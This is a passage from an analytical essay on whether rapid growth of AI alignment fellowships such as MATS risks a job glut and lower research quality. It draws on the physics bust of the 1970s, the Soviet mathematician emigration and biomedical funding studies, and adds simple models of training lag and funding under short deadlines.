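Some people in the field advise rejected applicants to stop applying and start doing useful work unpaid. This can impress an employer, but it requires savings, and it is poor advice for someone with children or large student debts.

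### Leaving alignment

A fellow who leaves alignment probably has better options than a physicist had in 1971. Thousands of physicists left their field after years of specialised study, whereas a fellow has usually spent only months on alignment training, often after a computer science degree or a software job. Employers across the technology industry can use machine learning skills, although few will know what a particular fellowship involves. In the 2024 MATS survey, one former machine learning engineer thought that staying in their old job would have done more for their engineering skills.

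Being able to move into other work protects the fellow, but it may work against the purpose of the training. A physicist who moved into medical instruments did no harm to physics, but an alignment fellow who joins a team building more capable AI may speed up the development of the systems that alignment researchers are trying to make safe. The two kinds of work use many of the same skills. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists reinforcement learning and machine learning systems among the tracks for fellows starting in January 2027, alongside AI safety and security.

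Few MATS alumni seem to have moved into AI capabilities work so far. One of the 72 respondents in 2024 said they worked on capabilities, and MATS learned of two more from later replies. Two of these three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities, though one also worked on alignment. The true number is probably higher, since people who had left alignment had less reason to answer. But even if 5% of MATS's 631 alumni worked on capabilities, that would be about 32 people, compared with around 3,000 employees at Anthropic alone. They would probably make little difference to the pace of AI development, but their departure would matter more to alignment, which has so few experienced researchers to replace them.

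### Longer contracts and financial reserves

A longer contract gives researchers time for work that can't be finished in three months. In August 2026, MATS announced a residency with a salary, health insurance and a retirement plan. One track is a two-year staff research post. Another is partly for MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company, and for recent PhD graduates who want an alternative to a postdoc. At the end, residents get four to eight weeks of support while they arrange their next step.

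The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. MATS will accept up to 30 a year and wants people who already have a substantial body of work. Even if it took only its own recent fellows, it would have room for about one in twelve of them. Thirty year-long posts at the lowest salary would cost its donors $4.65 million, not counting computing and overheads.

Multi-year grants mainly move risk from researchers to donors, who lose some freedom to change their minds. That seems fair, since a foundation can survive a bad year more easily than a young researcher can. But these grants don't create more posts from the same budget.

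The evidence for financial reserves is stronger. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied American biomedical laboratories whose main research grants were due for renewal. The National Institutes of Health eventually renewed every grant in the study, but the new money came over 30 days late for more than a fifth of them. The study used tax and university records to compare the later careers of people in laboratories whose money came late with those of people whose funding continued without a break.

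In laboratories with only one such grant, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. For graduate students and postdocs, the effect was 6.1 points. The effect on laboratory staff as a whole lasted at least five years. About half of those who stopped working in the United States seem to have left the country. Those who kept working there earned 20% less than their counterparts. Professors' employment was unaffected.

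In laboratories with several of these grants, a funding gap had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings. This is good evidence that a financial cushion protects people, although a second grant isn't quite the same as cash reserves.

Tham and colleagues also found that funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Much of the damage therefore seems to happen early, when a laboratory can't pay salaries and nobody knows when the money will come. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had taken another job by the time the grant arrived.

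An alignment organisation could therefore prevent a good deal of harm with a fairly small reserve. If it had ten researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, three months of staff costs would be $500,000. Donors would have to pay for this and accept that grantees will hold money they aren't spending. They could also set up a shared fund that makes emergency loans within days, which would tie up less money than a separate reserve at every organisation. Reserves would have given the organisations that lost grants in the FTX collapse time to find other donors, but they would have helped physicists much less in the 1970s, when research budgets stayed low for years.

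### Permanent staff and fewer trainees

American biomedicine has debated more fundamental changes for over a decade. Bourne (2013), in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, criticised the assumption that students and postdocs should do most laboratory work, which sustains demand for trainees even when jobs are scarce. Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, blamed the long-held belief that biomedical science would always grow rapidly. Their proposals included more permanent staff scientists and fewer trainees.

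About 30 scientific leaders then examined the proposals. According to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*, they agreed about the problems but not the solutions, and the idea of admitting fewer PhD students was especially controversial.

The National Cancer Institute (NCI) has tried a version of the staff-scientist proposal. Its R50 award pays the salaries of experienced laboratory and data scientists, partly because relying on students and postdocs had made many laboratories unstable. NIH's *PAR-22-187*, a call for applications, explains that existing staff posts offered too little recognition and independent funding to keep the best people. One recipient, Laura Pascal of the University of Pittsburgh, told NCI that she now worried less about her job and could spend more time on research. Her account is encouraging, but a testimonial on the funder's website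 is weak evidence that the programme works.

Biomedicine as a whole has not solved the problem. *Building tomorrow's biomedical workforce* (Bankston, Layton and Van Wart, 2025) still lists long training, uncertain careers and unstable funding among the field's difficulties.

Permanent posts would be particularly useful in alignment because staff researchers could supervise newcomers as well as do their own work. But the lowest residency salary, $155,000, would cover about eight 12-week MATS stipends. Training eight people looks more productive in a grant report, even if an organisation with too many juniors would benefit more from one experienced researcher. AI companies can fund these posts themselves, while nonprofits would need donors to commit for several years.

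Limiting the number of trainees would cost donors nothing and would be easier in alignment than in biomedicine. MATS could reduce its next cohort within months, and the few large donors could ask the other programmes they fund to do the same, but they couldn't stop AI companies from expanding their own fellowships. A fixed limit would also turn away some people who would have become excellent researchers, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance. Programmes would do better to expand only as fast as employers add supervised posts.

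### Placement data and shared applications

Applicants could make better decisions if they knew what happened to earlier fellows. Zurek found little information about how many technical fellows build careers in the field. A single retention rate isn't enough, because it can combine permanent jobs with short grants, as the 2024 MATS figures show. A useful report would cover everyone who finished a programme, including those who didn't reply, and give their position a year later and the length of their contract. The American Institute of Physics collected similar details from graduates in 1970, so this standard seems reasonable.

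Collecting the data would take some staff time, and donors could make it a condition of funding. There is no direct evidence that collecting it would improve fellows' careers. In the early 1970s, physics students responded to news of scarce jobs, perhaps too strongly, so clear information can at least change what people choose.

Shared applications would reduce the hours applicants waste. Astra has let applicants reuse their coding score and references from MATS, which saved about two hours for the applicant who kept a log. Zurek suggests that programmes send people who narrowly miss a place straight to the interview stage at another programme, or keep a shared database of promising candidates. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposed joint recruitment for similar jobs.

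Programmes would have to pay for a common system and agree on what it should measure. Relying on it too heavily would also be risky, because even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. At present, someone whom one programme wrongly rejects can try the next, but a single shared score could lead every programme to make the same mistake. It would be safer to share forms and references but leave programmes to make their own judgements.

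### Training for other roles

Some fellows may struggle because they trained for research when employers needed programme managers, operations staff or grantmakers. About seven fellowships prepare people for work outside research, with around 300 places between them in 2026. The Generator Residency planned its first three-month programme for that summer, in which 15 to 30 people would run projects such as conferences and recruitment schemes. Its organisers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have one within a year.

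The case for these programmes rests mainly on employers' complaints, since few results are available. Employers also have reason to be wary of beginners in such roles, because a mistake in payroll or visas can disrupt a whole organisation, while a weak research project may waste only a mentor's time. Placements alongside experienced staff would probably be more useful than courses, but they would take time from people who are already scarce. The donors that fund research fellowships would probably have to pay for the placements too.

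Only a few hundred people do operations work in AI safety. If 300 people a year trained for it and most wanted jobs in the field, they could fill the vacancies very quickly. Donors who expanded operations training as fast as they expanded research fellowships might soon create a surplus of operations staff as well.

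## Does rapid growth lower the quality of research?

Rapid growth could damage research even if every newcomer to the field found a secure job. Postwar physics is a good place to look for such damage because it grew fast enough to change how physicists published, taught and chose their problems.

### The *Physical Review* outgrows its readers

The *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Samuel Goudsmit edited it throughout that period. According to Kaiser, Goudsmit started part-time with two secretaries and one full-time assistant, and by the early 1970s the office had a staff of thirty. Authors submitted 1,379 articles in 1955, twice as many in 1965 and nearly three times as many in 1968.

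In 1966 Goudsmit told a colleague that the journal had once been like a neighbourhood grocery but was now a supermarket with a hidden manager, where "lots of things are just done by routine rather than by human judgment". His office was trying out a punch-card system to match articles with referees. This doesn't show that the referees did a worse job, and an editor with thousands of submissions may treat authors more fairly by following a routine than by relying on people he knows.

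Readers had more obvious trouble keeping up. By 1962 single issues were approaching 500 pages, the most the printer could bind. Goudsmit thought subscribers had long felt overwhelmed and were looking only at the few articles in their own narrow field. He advised them to tear out what they wanted and throw the rest away. A physicist at Caltech did this with the 1963 issues and reduced two feet of shelf space to a few inches.

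The American Physical Society, which published the journal, was slow to divide it. Most members who voted in a 1955 ballot wanted a split, but influential members of the society's council objected to separating physics into compartments. The society began printing the journal in two sections in 1963. When it let members take just one section in 1965, only 45% kept both.

In 1970 the society finally split the journal into four to cope with the growth in submissions. These had risen by an average of 280 a year for seven years, and then by 420 in 1968, but they fell by 115 in 1970 and stayed level for the rest of the decade.

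Specialists can do excellent work, but a nuclear physicist who reads only nuclear physics is less likely to notice when an idea from another speciality would help. Postwar physics still produced many discoveries. In his lecture, Kaiser describes an exponential rise in reports of new particles, although larger accelerators probably contributed more to this than larger numbers of physicists did.

### Larger classes and quantum mechanics

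Growth had a clearer effect on teaching. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale, generally predicts only the probabilities of different results, and physicists have debated since the 1920s what this implies about the world. Before the war, American professors taught this debate along with the mathematics. The debate took up nearly a fifth of J. Robert Oppenheimer's lecture notes at Berkeley in 1939. By the mid-1950s, most professors mainly taught students to calculate.

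Kaiser (2020), in *Quantum Legacies*, links the change to class size. He compared lecture notes from first-year graduate courses in the 1950s with enrollment. Where classes were three times as large, professors spent about a fifth as much of their time on conceptual puzzles. Lothar Nordheim, who had a dozen students at Duke University in 1950, began with what the theory does to the idea of cause and effect. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many at Cornell, told his students he would not follow the textbook closely because it contained "too much philosophy".

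Calculations were also easier to mark than essays. The 33 textbooks that American physicists published for these courses between 1949 and 1979 contained 6,261 homework problems, and only about 10% required students to discuss their answers in words. Students at Caltech kept notebooks of examiners' questions so that others could prepare. In 1953 one student complained that the time he had spent on paradoxes "was of no use in the exam".

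Kaiser considers two other explanations for the change. Wartime projects had taught physicists to produce numerical results quickly, but some veterans of those projects, including Nordheim, still taught the conceptual questions afterwards. Industrial employers might have preferred people who could calculate, but Kaiser found no correlation between the kind of course students took and where they later worked.

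The timing of the reversal supports his explanation, since the subject became more conceptual just as professors had fewer papers to mark. Stanford's physics department admitted 37 graduate students in 1969 and only 16 in 1972. In September 1972, essay or short-answer questions made up 40% of the problems on its revised examination, nearly double their share in the previous decade. New textbooks also included many more discussion questions. Class size may not have been the only cause, since students' interests were also changing in the early 1970s.

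Large enrolments also affected research. In the early 1950s Berkeley let a young theorist go after a year and a half, although his department head thought his research and teaching more than adequate. The theorist worked on difficult points in quantum field theory that might prove important but did not supply manageable thesis topics. With more than 200 graduate students, the department wanted someone "more useful to us".

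Kaiser denies that this was a "dumbing down", and he has a good case. Some homework problems in the standard textbook of the 1950s and 1960s would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. Students became much more technically skilled but had less time to ask what the equations meant.

Some of those questions returned in the 1970s, after the bust, and Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011) gives underemployed physicists part of the credit. They had time to spare and no department to please, so they could work on problems that had seemed a poor choice for a career. This was a benefit of the bust, but a few secure posts for unfashionable work would have served the same purpose without putting anyone out of a job.

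### American mathematicians and the Soviet arrivals

The collapse of the Soviet Union provides a better test of what happens when many researchers enter a field at once. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and specialised in different subjects. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the collapse, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

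*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares American mathematicians whose research had overlapped closely with Soviet work to those whose research had not. Hardly anyone had foreseen the Soviet collapse, so mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with it in mind.

Universities added few posts for the newcomers. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that trained PhD students rose from 6,008 to 6,147. At the 82 leading institutions it fell from 3,740 to 3,613.

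American mathematicians in the quarter most exposed to Soviet competition wrote 16% to 20% fewer papers in the most-cited tenth, depending on how Borjas and Doran measured the overlap between their research and Soviet research. They published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, compared with the 5,100 expected from their earlier careers. Overlap also made mathematicians more likely to stop publishing, and this effect was much larger in the first ten years of a career.

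The arrival of Soviet émigrés increased the total number of American mathematics papers little, if at all. Established Americans and émigrés together published 9,245 papers a year, slightly fewer than the 9,482 predicted for the Americans alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. A longer-term estimate was slightly higher than predicted, but that difference was not significant either.

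The émigrés' papers can't have directly displaced all the missing American ones. The most exposed Americans published about 1,050 fewer papers a year than predicted, while the émigrés published only 371. Mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union had also begun to compete for space in Western journals, which may explain part of the gap.

These newcomers were very different from new alignment fellows. They came from the top of Soviet mathematics and went on to publish more than most of their American colleagues, so the Americans were hurt by strong competition rather than by having to supervise beginners. The main lesson for alignment is that if employers don't add posts, even excellent recruits may mostly replace other people's work instead of adding to it.

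None of this evidence measures the average quality of research. Page counts measure volume, and lecture notes show what professors chose to teach. Citations come closer, but they also depend on how many other people are competing for readers' attention. To find out whether physics papers got worse, historians would need experts to judge random samples from 1950 and 1970. The experts would already know which ideas had turned out to matter, so a fair comparison would be difficult.

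### Why supervision limits growth

In alignment, growth is most likely to damage quality by leaving juniors with too little supervision. A beginner may spend weeks on an experiment that can't answer the question, or mistake a programming error for a discovery. An experienced mentor can often spot the problem in minutes, but only after looking carefully at the work. A field's mentor capacity is the number of juniors its experienced researchers can supervise well.

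A mentor with eight hours a week could give two fellows four hours each or eight fellows one hour each. Eight fellows would probably finish more projects, but the mentor would catch fewer mistakes in each one. The programme's managers might not notice the difference, because the count of completed papers would rise either way.

Training new mentors takes time as well. Suppose 100 mentors supervise 200 fellows a year, and a fellow needs five years to become a good mentor. If programmes grow by 30% a year, they will be training about 740 fellows a year by the time today's fellows are ready to supervise. Unless earlier fellows or researchers from other fields also become mentors, each mentor will have more than seven fellows instead of two.

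However, MATS does not seem to be limited by its number of willing mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept only 80. By summer 2026 it had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. Some mentors supervised jointly, but there is still little sign that the typical mentor was overloaded.

This is compatible with employers' complaints about a shortage of senior staff, because mentoring a fellow for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. Researchers may also ask for more fellows than they can supervise well, and MATS selects mentors partly on experts' opinions of their research directions. The field may have enough researchers willing to mentor fellows briefly but still lack people who can run good research teams.

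### Independence and research taste

Some employers told MATS that three-month projects were too short to show whether a fellow can work independently. If a mentor suggests the question, approves the plan and corrects the work each week, a fellow who follows advice well may produce much the same paper as one who needed little help, and an employer who sees only the paper can't tell them apart. A longer placement reveals more because the fellow eventually has to decide what to do next.

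Some employers suggested that every mentor fill in a standard evaluation covering independence, research taste, speed and communication. This would take little effort, and employers find an evaluation from a known alignment researcher more useful than a professor's routine praise. But mentors already rate fellows on four qualities, and MATS (2026) found that the ratings mostly rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 60% to 70% of the variation. This is probably because a good overall impression raises every mark. Employers would probably learn more if mentors described who had chosen the question, or what the fellow did when the first experiment failed, than if they gave another mark out of ten.

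Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions and scope projects without constant guidance. MATS calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. People learn taste by making choices and seeing how they turn out, but it may take years to discover whether a question was worth asking. In a 12-week program, a fellow makes very few of these choices, and the mentor has often already made the biggest one.

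Fellows can also learn by listening to a good researcher reject ideas and explain why. This takes a lot of the mentor's time, so programmes are likely to lose it first when they expand. Technical skills are easier to teach to large groups, as physics professors found when they set the same calculations for a hundred students. But these are also the skills AI agents are most likely to replace.

### How MATS chose its fellows in 2026

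For summer 2026, MATS reviewed all its applicants centrally for the first time. In the first stage, a language model leniently screened their background and motivation, and about 90% passed.

Language models then marked the remaining applications against written criteria. For applicants who wanted to run experiments, MATS combined the marks like this:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

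Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also weighted research skills by relevance. It counted them in full if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they had applied for, at 85% if it was in a neighbouring area and at 60% if it was distant.

Suppose the marks are out of five, and an applicant gets 5 for research skills, 3 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills. With directly relevant experience the score is 4.0. With distant experience it is 3.0, the same as for someone with directly relevant experience and a 3 for everything. That may be sensible for a 12-week project, which leaves little time to learn a new subject. But it makes it harder for an outstanding biologist or economist to get in, and such people might bring ideas the field doesn't have. MATS staff set the weights by judgement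 instead of fitting them to data, according to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*

Mentors made the final choice, but the language models' marks removed 1,187 people at this stage before a mentor's team had reviewed them, nearly twice the 615 whom the teams then left unranked. Relying on the marks substituted routine for judgement, the same trade that Goudsmit described, though with more than 2,000 applications MATS probably could not have avoided it entirely.

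### What predicted success

MATS tested its methods using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who succeeded at some stage had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who did not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

| Information about applicants | Link with selection | Link with later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, 2026 | 0.68 among applicants who reached mentors | no data yet |
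| Research-taste test, 2026 | 0.63 | no data yet |
| Coding test, three earlier cohorts | 0.70–0.78 | almost none with mentors' ratings |
| Reviewers' mark for publication record | – | the most consistent predictor of ratings and later papers |

The weighted score therefore modestly predicted which applicants mentors would want. Its AUC was higher across all applicants, at 0.82, but that figure overstates the score's predictive power because most low-scoring applicants never reached the mentors who might have ranked them.

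Being selected also doesn't guarantee that someone will do good research. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* provides the best evidence on performance. It compares applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave those fellows. Application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, which is true of only one cohort. Each analysis covered between 55 and 67 fellows. With about six pieces of information on each of 60 fellows, chance alone would account for about 10% of the variation, so the 8% result is no better than chance.

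MATS concluded that it should give the coding test less weight or drop it, which may go too far. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, most of whom had presumably done well on the test. The test could therefore predict little about their ratings and still help to screen out weaker applicants. Publication record has the opposite problem of looking more useful than it is, since it may predict later papers partly because people who have already had good supervisors and equipment know how to get published.

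The research-taste test asked applicants to assess an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. The test results had almost no correlation with the weighted score, so the test seems to measure something the score doesn't. But mentors' teams had apparently seen the results, which may have influenced the rankings.

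MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the test. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants who exceeded expectations. Either AI models have some research taste, or the test rewards something else they do well.

MATS could probably expand somewhat without running out of good fellows, provided it could supervise them properly. If applications reveal so little about who will do well, some of the people it rejects would probably have done as well as some it admits. Mentors also ranked 50% more people than received offers. MATS suspects that its applicant pool limits the quality of its fellows more than its selection method does, but its own results support the opposite view at least as strongly.

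MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* provides the most direct evidence on growth and quality. Over four successive cohorts before summer 2026, cohorts grew while mentors' average ratings stayed between about 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten, and between a quarter and a third of fellows scored 8 or more.

This is mildly reassuring, since some mentors would surely have noticed if growth had brought in many weak fellows. But ratings tend to stay around the same figure even when quality changes, because people compare fellows with others they have recently worked with. The mentors also changed between cohorts, and the new ones may have been more generous. Mentors also rated the fellows, not whether their research was correct or useful.

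### Fellows' papers and fashionable topics

No independent group appears to have published an assessment of the quality of fellows' papers. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a 584-entry tracker that counts alumni's papers and citations, but these counts don't measure whether the results are reliable.

Acceptance at a leading conference is at least an outside judgement. According to MATS's cohort figures, 68 of the 106 respondents to the 2025 survey had published something since their fellowship, and 35 had a paper at a top conference, though successful alumni were more likely to respond. The share with a top conference paper was 47% in the older cohorts (4.0 to 6.1) and 24% in the next four. Recent fellows had had less time to finish papers and get them through review, and MATS attributes most of the fall in publication to this.

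When asked what they had gained from MATS, 32 respondents named research or technical skill and 30 named a stronger résumé, though they could name more than one benefit. If much of a fellowship's value comes from the credential, the careers of its alumni will be a poor guide to how much they learned about doing research.

Fellows have a strong reason to want a quick publication. At the end of an earlier MATS programme, more than 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. With 12 weeks to do research, it makes sense for them to choose a question that will almost certainly produce a paper, even if a riskier one matters more. Berkeley's physics department in the 1950s similarly preferred research that yielded manageable thesis topics.

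There is some evidence that fellows concentrate on a few kinds of work. Interpretability featured in 52% of presentations at that earlier programme. According to MATS, 107 of the 126 people who received offers in 2026 had selected the empirical track, and 36 had selected theory (applicants could select both). But a popular area isn't necessarily overcrowded. Experiments on AI models can cover many different questions, and interpretability may have deserved half the effort. Showing overcrowding would require evidence that another researcher on a popular topic now adds less than one on a neglected topic would.

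Growth can also widen the range of topics a field studies. Kaiser gives the example of American historians, who supervised record numbers of doctoral students around 1970. Social history, the study of ordinary people's lives, accounted for 6.8% of history dissertations in 1958 and 27.1% in 1978. Kaiser suggests that professors may have welcomed it partly because it offered almost unlimited new topics. He presents this as a possibility to investigate, and also credits the social movements of the time. Alignment fellows might likewise work on a wider range of topics if mentors agree to supervise unusual projects. MATS consults experts with different views of the field when it chooses mentors, which could help, but an idea that most experts consider odd may still score badly.

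### Ways to protect quality

**Research managers** are the easiest of the proposed remedies to expand. They help with plans and stalled projects, and MATS points out that fellows tell them about problems they would hide from a mentor who will be evaluating their work.

Suppose each fellow needs four hours of help a week, and a research manager can provide one and a half of those hours. A mentor with ten hours a week could then supervise four fellows instead of two or three. The gain is limited because the manager can't replace the mentor's judgement about whether a result is believable or a question is worth asking. Evidence of the benefit is also thin. In the alumni survey, 13 people named individual support from MATS staff as helpful, far fewer than named skills or connections.

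**Senior academics** could supply judgement that research managers lack. *Industrializing a small field* recommended recruiting them directly, and evidence from Soviet mathematicians who emigrated gives this some support. Borjas and Doran found that students supervised by émigrés went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. The advantage remained when they compared students at the same university, although better students may have sought out the émigrés. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré also avoided the fall in highly cited work, but they didn't produce more of it than before.

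Newcomers are less likely to displace existing researchers in alignment, because employers already struggle to fill senior posts. A more likely problem is that professors will accept alignment funding and continue much the same research under a new name. Even a committed newcomer may not know which alignment questions others have already tried to answer. Funders could reduce both risks by paying for a joint project with an experienced alignment researcher before offering a large grant.

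More doctorates would give people time to learn how to choose good research questions. A student who spends five years on research can choose a poor question, find out why it was poor and try again, which hardly anyone can do in 12 weeks. But a student can finish a doctorate without learning this. At Berkeley in the 1950s, professors won favour by supplying topics for their many students. Borjas and Doran found that students did worse when their American supervisors had faced the most Soviet competition, so a student's prospects depend heavily on the supervisor's position.

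Longer training would also bring back the delay that hurt physicists. Doctorates therefore make the most sense for people who have already tried alignment research and found a strong supervisor. They would be a poor way to absorb surplus fellows.

Bounties would let people contribute without getting into a programme. A funder could publish a question and pay for a good answer from anyone. This would help capable people whom a noisy selection process had rejected. Bounties would suit problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They would suit open-ended research poorly, because someone experienced would have to read every entry and decide which ideas had merit. AI agents make that harder by letting people produce many more entries. Entrants also work without pay until they win, so people with savings have an advantage.

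The best use of bounties may be to check existing papers. A funder could pick 25 fellows' papers at random and pay outside researchers $10,000 per paper to try to reproduce the main result. This would cost $250,000, about what MATS pays in stipends to 14 fellows for 12 weeks. Repeating it every year would provide evidence on whether alignment research becomes less reliable as the number of researchers grows. Such evidence is missing for both alignment and postwar physics.

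## Does the comparison hold when training takes months and the work is urgent?

Someone who runs a fellowship could accept the history of the physics bust and still think it a poor guide to alignment. A fellowship takes about three months, whereas a doctoral student in 1970 had spent years on one subject. The AI industry is also much larger than the alignment field, needs many of the same skills, and can hire people who don't find alignment jobs. The hardest objection to answer is urgency. If the decisive alignment work falls within the next few years, it may make sense to recruit everyone possible now and accept a glut later.

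### Shorter training and smaller swings

In the cobweb model, swings come from the delay between choosing a field and entering it, so a shorter delay should make them smaller. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) gives the example of engineers from abroad, whom employers can recruit on temporary visas within about a year. This recruitment makes the cycles faster and the wage changes smaller.

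A small calculation shows how much the delay can matter. Let X be the number of researchers beyond what employers can pay for, and L the training lag in years. Suppose that for every 100 surplus researchers, 40 fewer people than usual start training each year, and that a shortage attracts extra people at the same rate. Then:

Change in X per year = −0.4 × (X as it was L years ago)

If a funding cut creates a surplus of 100 people and the lag is five years, the surplus stays at 100 for five years because people who enrolled before the cut keep graduating. It then falls by 40 a year and becomes a shortage, because the graduates of those years are the few who enrolled during the surplus. Ten years after the cut the field is 100 people short, and soon afterwards it is 150 short, a larger imbalance than the original surplus. With a lag of six months, the surplus shrinks to 80 after one year and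 to fewer than 30 after three, and no shortage follows.

With these numbers, short training removes the cycle. (In this model the swings disappear if 0.4 × L is below about 0.37, and grow if it is above about 1.57.) But L is the whole time from a change in the job market to a change in the number of people looking for work, including the time it takes people to notice. If funded extensions and flattering placement figures hide a surplus for two years, L rises to two and a half years and the swings return, although they still die out.

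Applicants don't yet seem to be responding to the scarcity of jobs. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd estimated that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year and the field by about 25%. If applications grew by 50% a year and the field by 25%, applications per post would rise by nearly three-quarters in three years.

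The five-year version of the calculation fits the supply of supervisors better, because becoming a good mentor still takes years. Some supervisors are already stretched. Kidd believed one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had had 18 people reporting to them. If programmes cut junior places sharply in response to a glut, the field could run short of supervisors several years later, much as universities ran short of engineering teachers in the early 1980s.

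### A small field beside a large industry

About 17,000 people with doctorates were working as physicists in 1973. By contrast, 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and just over a thousand in 2025. It also finds that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff. Even 1,000 surplus fellows a year would be few for the AI industry to hire, at least while it keeps growing.

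Fellows who leave also waste less training. If 1,000 physicists left the field after five-year doctorates and never used what they had learned, they would waste 5,000 person-years, compared with about 230 for 1,000 fellows who left after 12 weeks.

This is a real advantage, but low unemployment is weak evidence that alignment would escape what happened to physics. Kidd thought about 98% of MATS alumni had work of some kind. About 98% of physicists with doctorates also had work in early 1972, in the middle of the bust. Physicists suffered mainly from temporary posts and from jobs that made little use of their training. Alignment fellows could suffer in the same way even if nearly all of them had an income.

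It is a separate question whether the field should be pleased when its graduates join AI companies. In 2023 MATS said it kept its grants well below industry pay partly to deter people with little interest in safety. It also estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical researchers working on AI capabilities, many of whom it thought were doing pointless work such as image generation.

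If that estimate is right, a programme can lose several fellows to capabilities for each one it adds to safety and still do more good than harm. But the fellows a leading AI company hires are unlikely to be typical, and those who go into pretraining aren't doing pointless work. The estimate is also MATS's judgement of its own programme, so it deserves some caution.

### How likely must a short deadline be?

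Since 2022, MATS has tried to "parallelize" alignment by having many people work on different questions at once instead of a few people taking them in turn. It acknowledged that rapid growth was risky and that slower, more careful research would make sense if advanced AI were a long way off. Its case for growth therefore depends on how soon such AI arrives.

In January 2026, Kidd preferred a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a median date of about 2033 for artificial general intelligence and roughly a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2028. The forecast defined artificial general intelligence partly by a two-hour conversation in which an expert tries to expose the machine. Kidd argued for planning around 2033 while worrying most about the earlier dates, which would leave less time to prepare.

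A simple formula shows what this implies for a funder. Suppose a fund B pays for researchers who each cost c to train and s a year to employ, and the work lasts T years. The number of researchers it can support is:

N = B ÷ (c + s × T)

If B is 100 and both c and s are 1, the fund supports 25 people for three years or about 6 people for fifteen.

The large group does 75 researcher-years of work, all of it within three years. The small group does 94, because less of the money goes on training, but it does only 19 of them in the first three years. If the work has to be finished in three years, the large group is four times as useful. If there turn out to be fifteen years, it is only a fifth less useful. Let p be the chance of the three-year deadline. The large group is the better bet when:

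75 > 19p + 94(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 25%.

More realistic costs strengthen the case for hurrying. A 12-week MATS fellowship includes a stipend of about $18,000 and up to $44,000 in computing, and housing, food and staff might bring the total to $100,000. Kidd put salaries at $100,000 to $170,000 for research scientists at the nonprofit FAR.AI, and above $300,000 for most roles at METR. The second row of the table uses a fund of $100 million and $250,000 a year for each researcher.

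| Assumptions | Large group, 3 years of work | Small group, 3-year deadline | Small group, 15-year deadline | Large group is better if the chance of a 3-year deadline is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and a year's employment cost the same | 75 | 19 | 94 | over 25% |
| Realistic costs | 353 | 78 | 390 | over 12% |
| Realistic costs, and researchers improve | 353 | 78 | 701 | over 56% |

The third row allows for experience by assuming that a researcher does half a unit of useful work in the first year, one in the second, one and a half in the third and two in every later year. The large group's total doesn't change, but the small group becomes far more valuable if it has fifteen years. A 20% chance of a short deadline justifies the large group in the second row but is much too low to justify it in the third.

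The third row is probably closer to the truth if the fund hires beginners, since few people do their best research in their first year. The second is fairer if it hires people who already have ten years of research experience. Urgency is therefore a better argument for recruiting experienced people than for taking on more junior ones.

The formula also leaves out every limit except money. If only three seniors are available for the project, and each can supervise four juniors, the fund in the first example can employ 15 people instead of 25, leaving 40 of its 100 units unspent however close the deadline is.

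Automation could make training beginners for a short deadline even less worthwhile. If AI systems take over most alignment research within a few years, a beginner who needs two years to become useful may be ready just as the work disappears. Kidd said most of the field's resources were already going towards getting AI systems to speed up alignment research. He thought it would be easier to hand work to those systems if people understood more beforehand. That is a good reason to pay for research now, but again mostly research by people who can already do it.

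### The Manhattan Project as a model

*Industrializing a small field*, the August 2026 essay, draws on the Second World War for a way to grow a field quickly. It opens with a near failure. British scientists had calculated that an atomic bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not the tons estimated earlier. They sent a report to the head of the American uranium committee, who locked it in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to the United States and pressed the matter in person.

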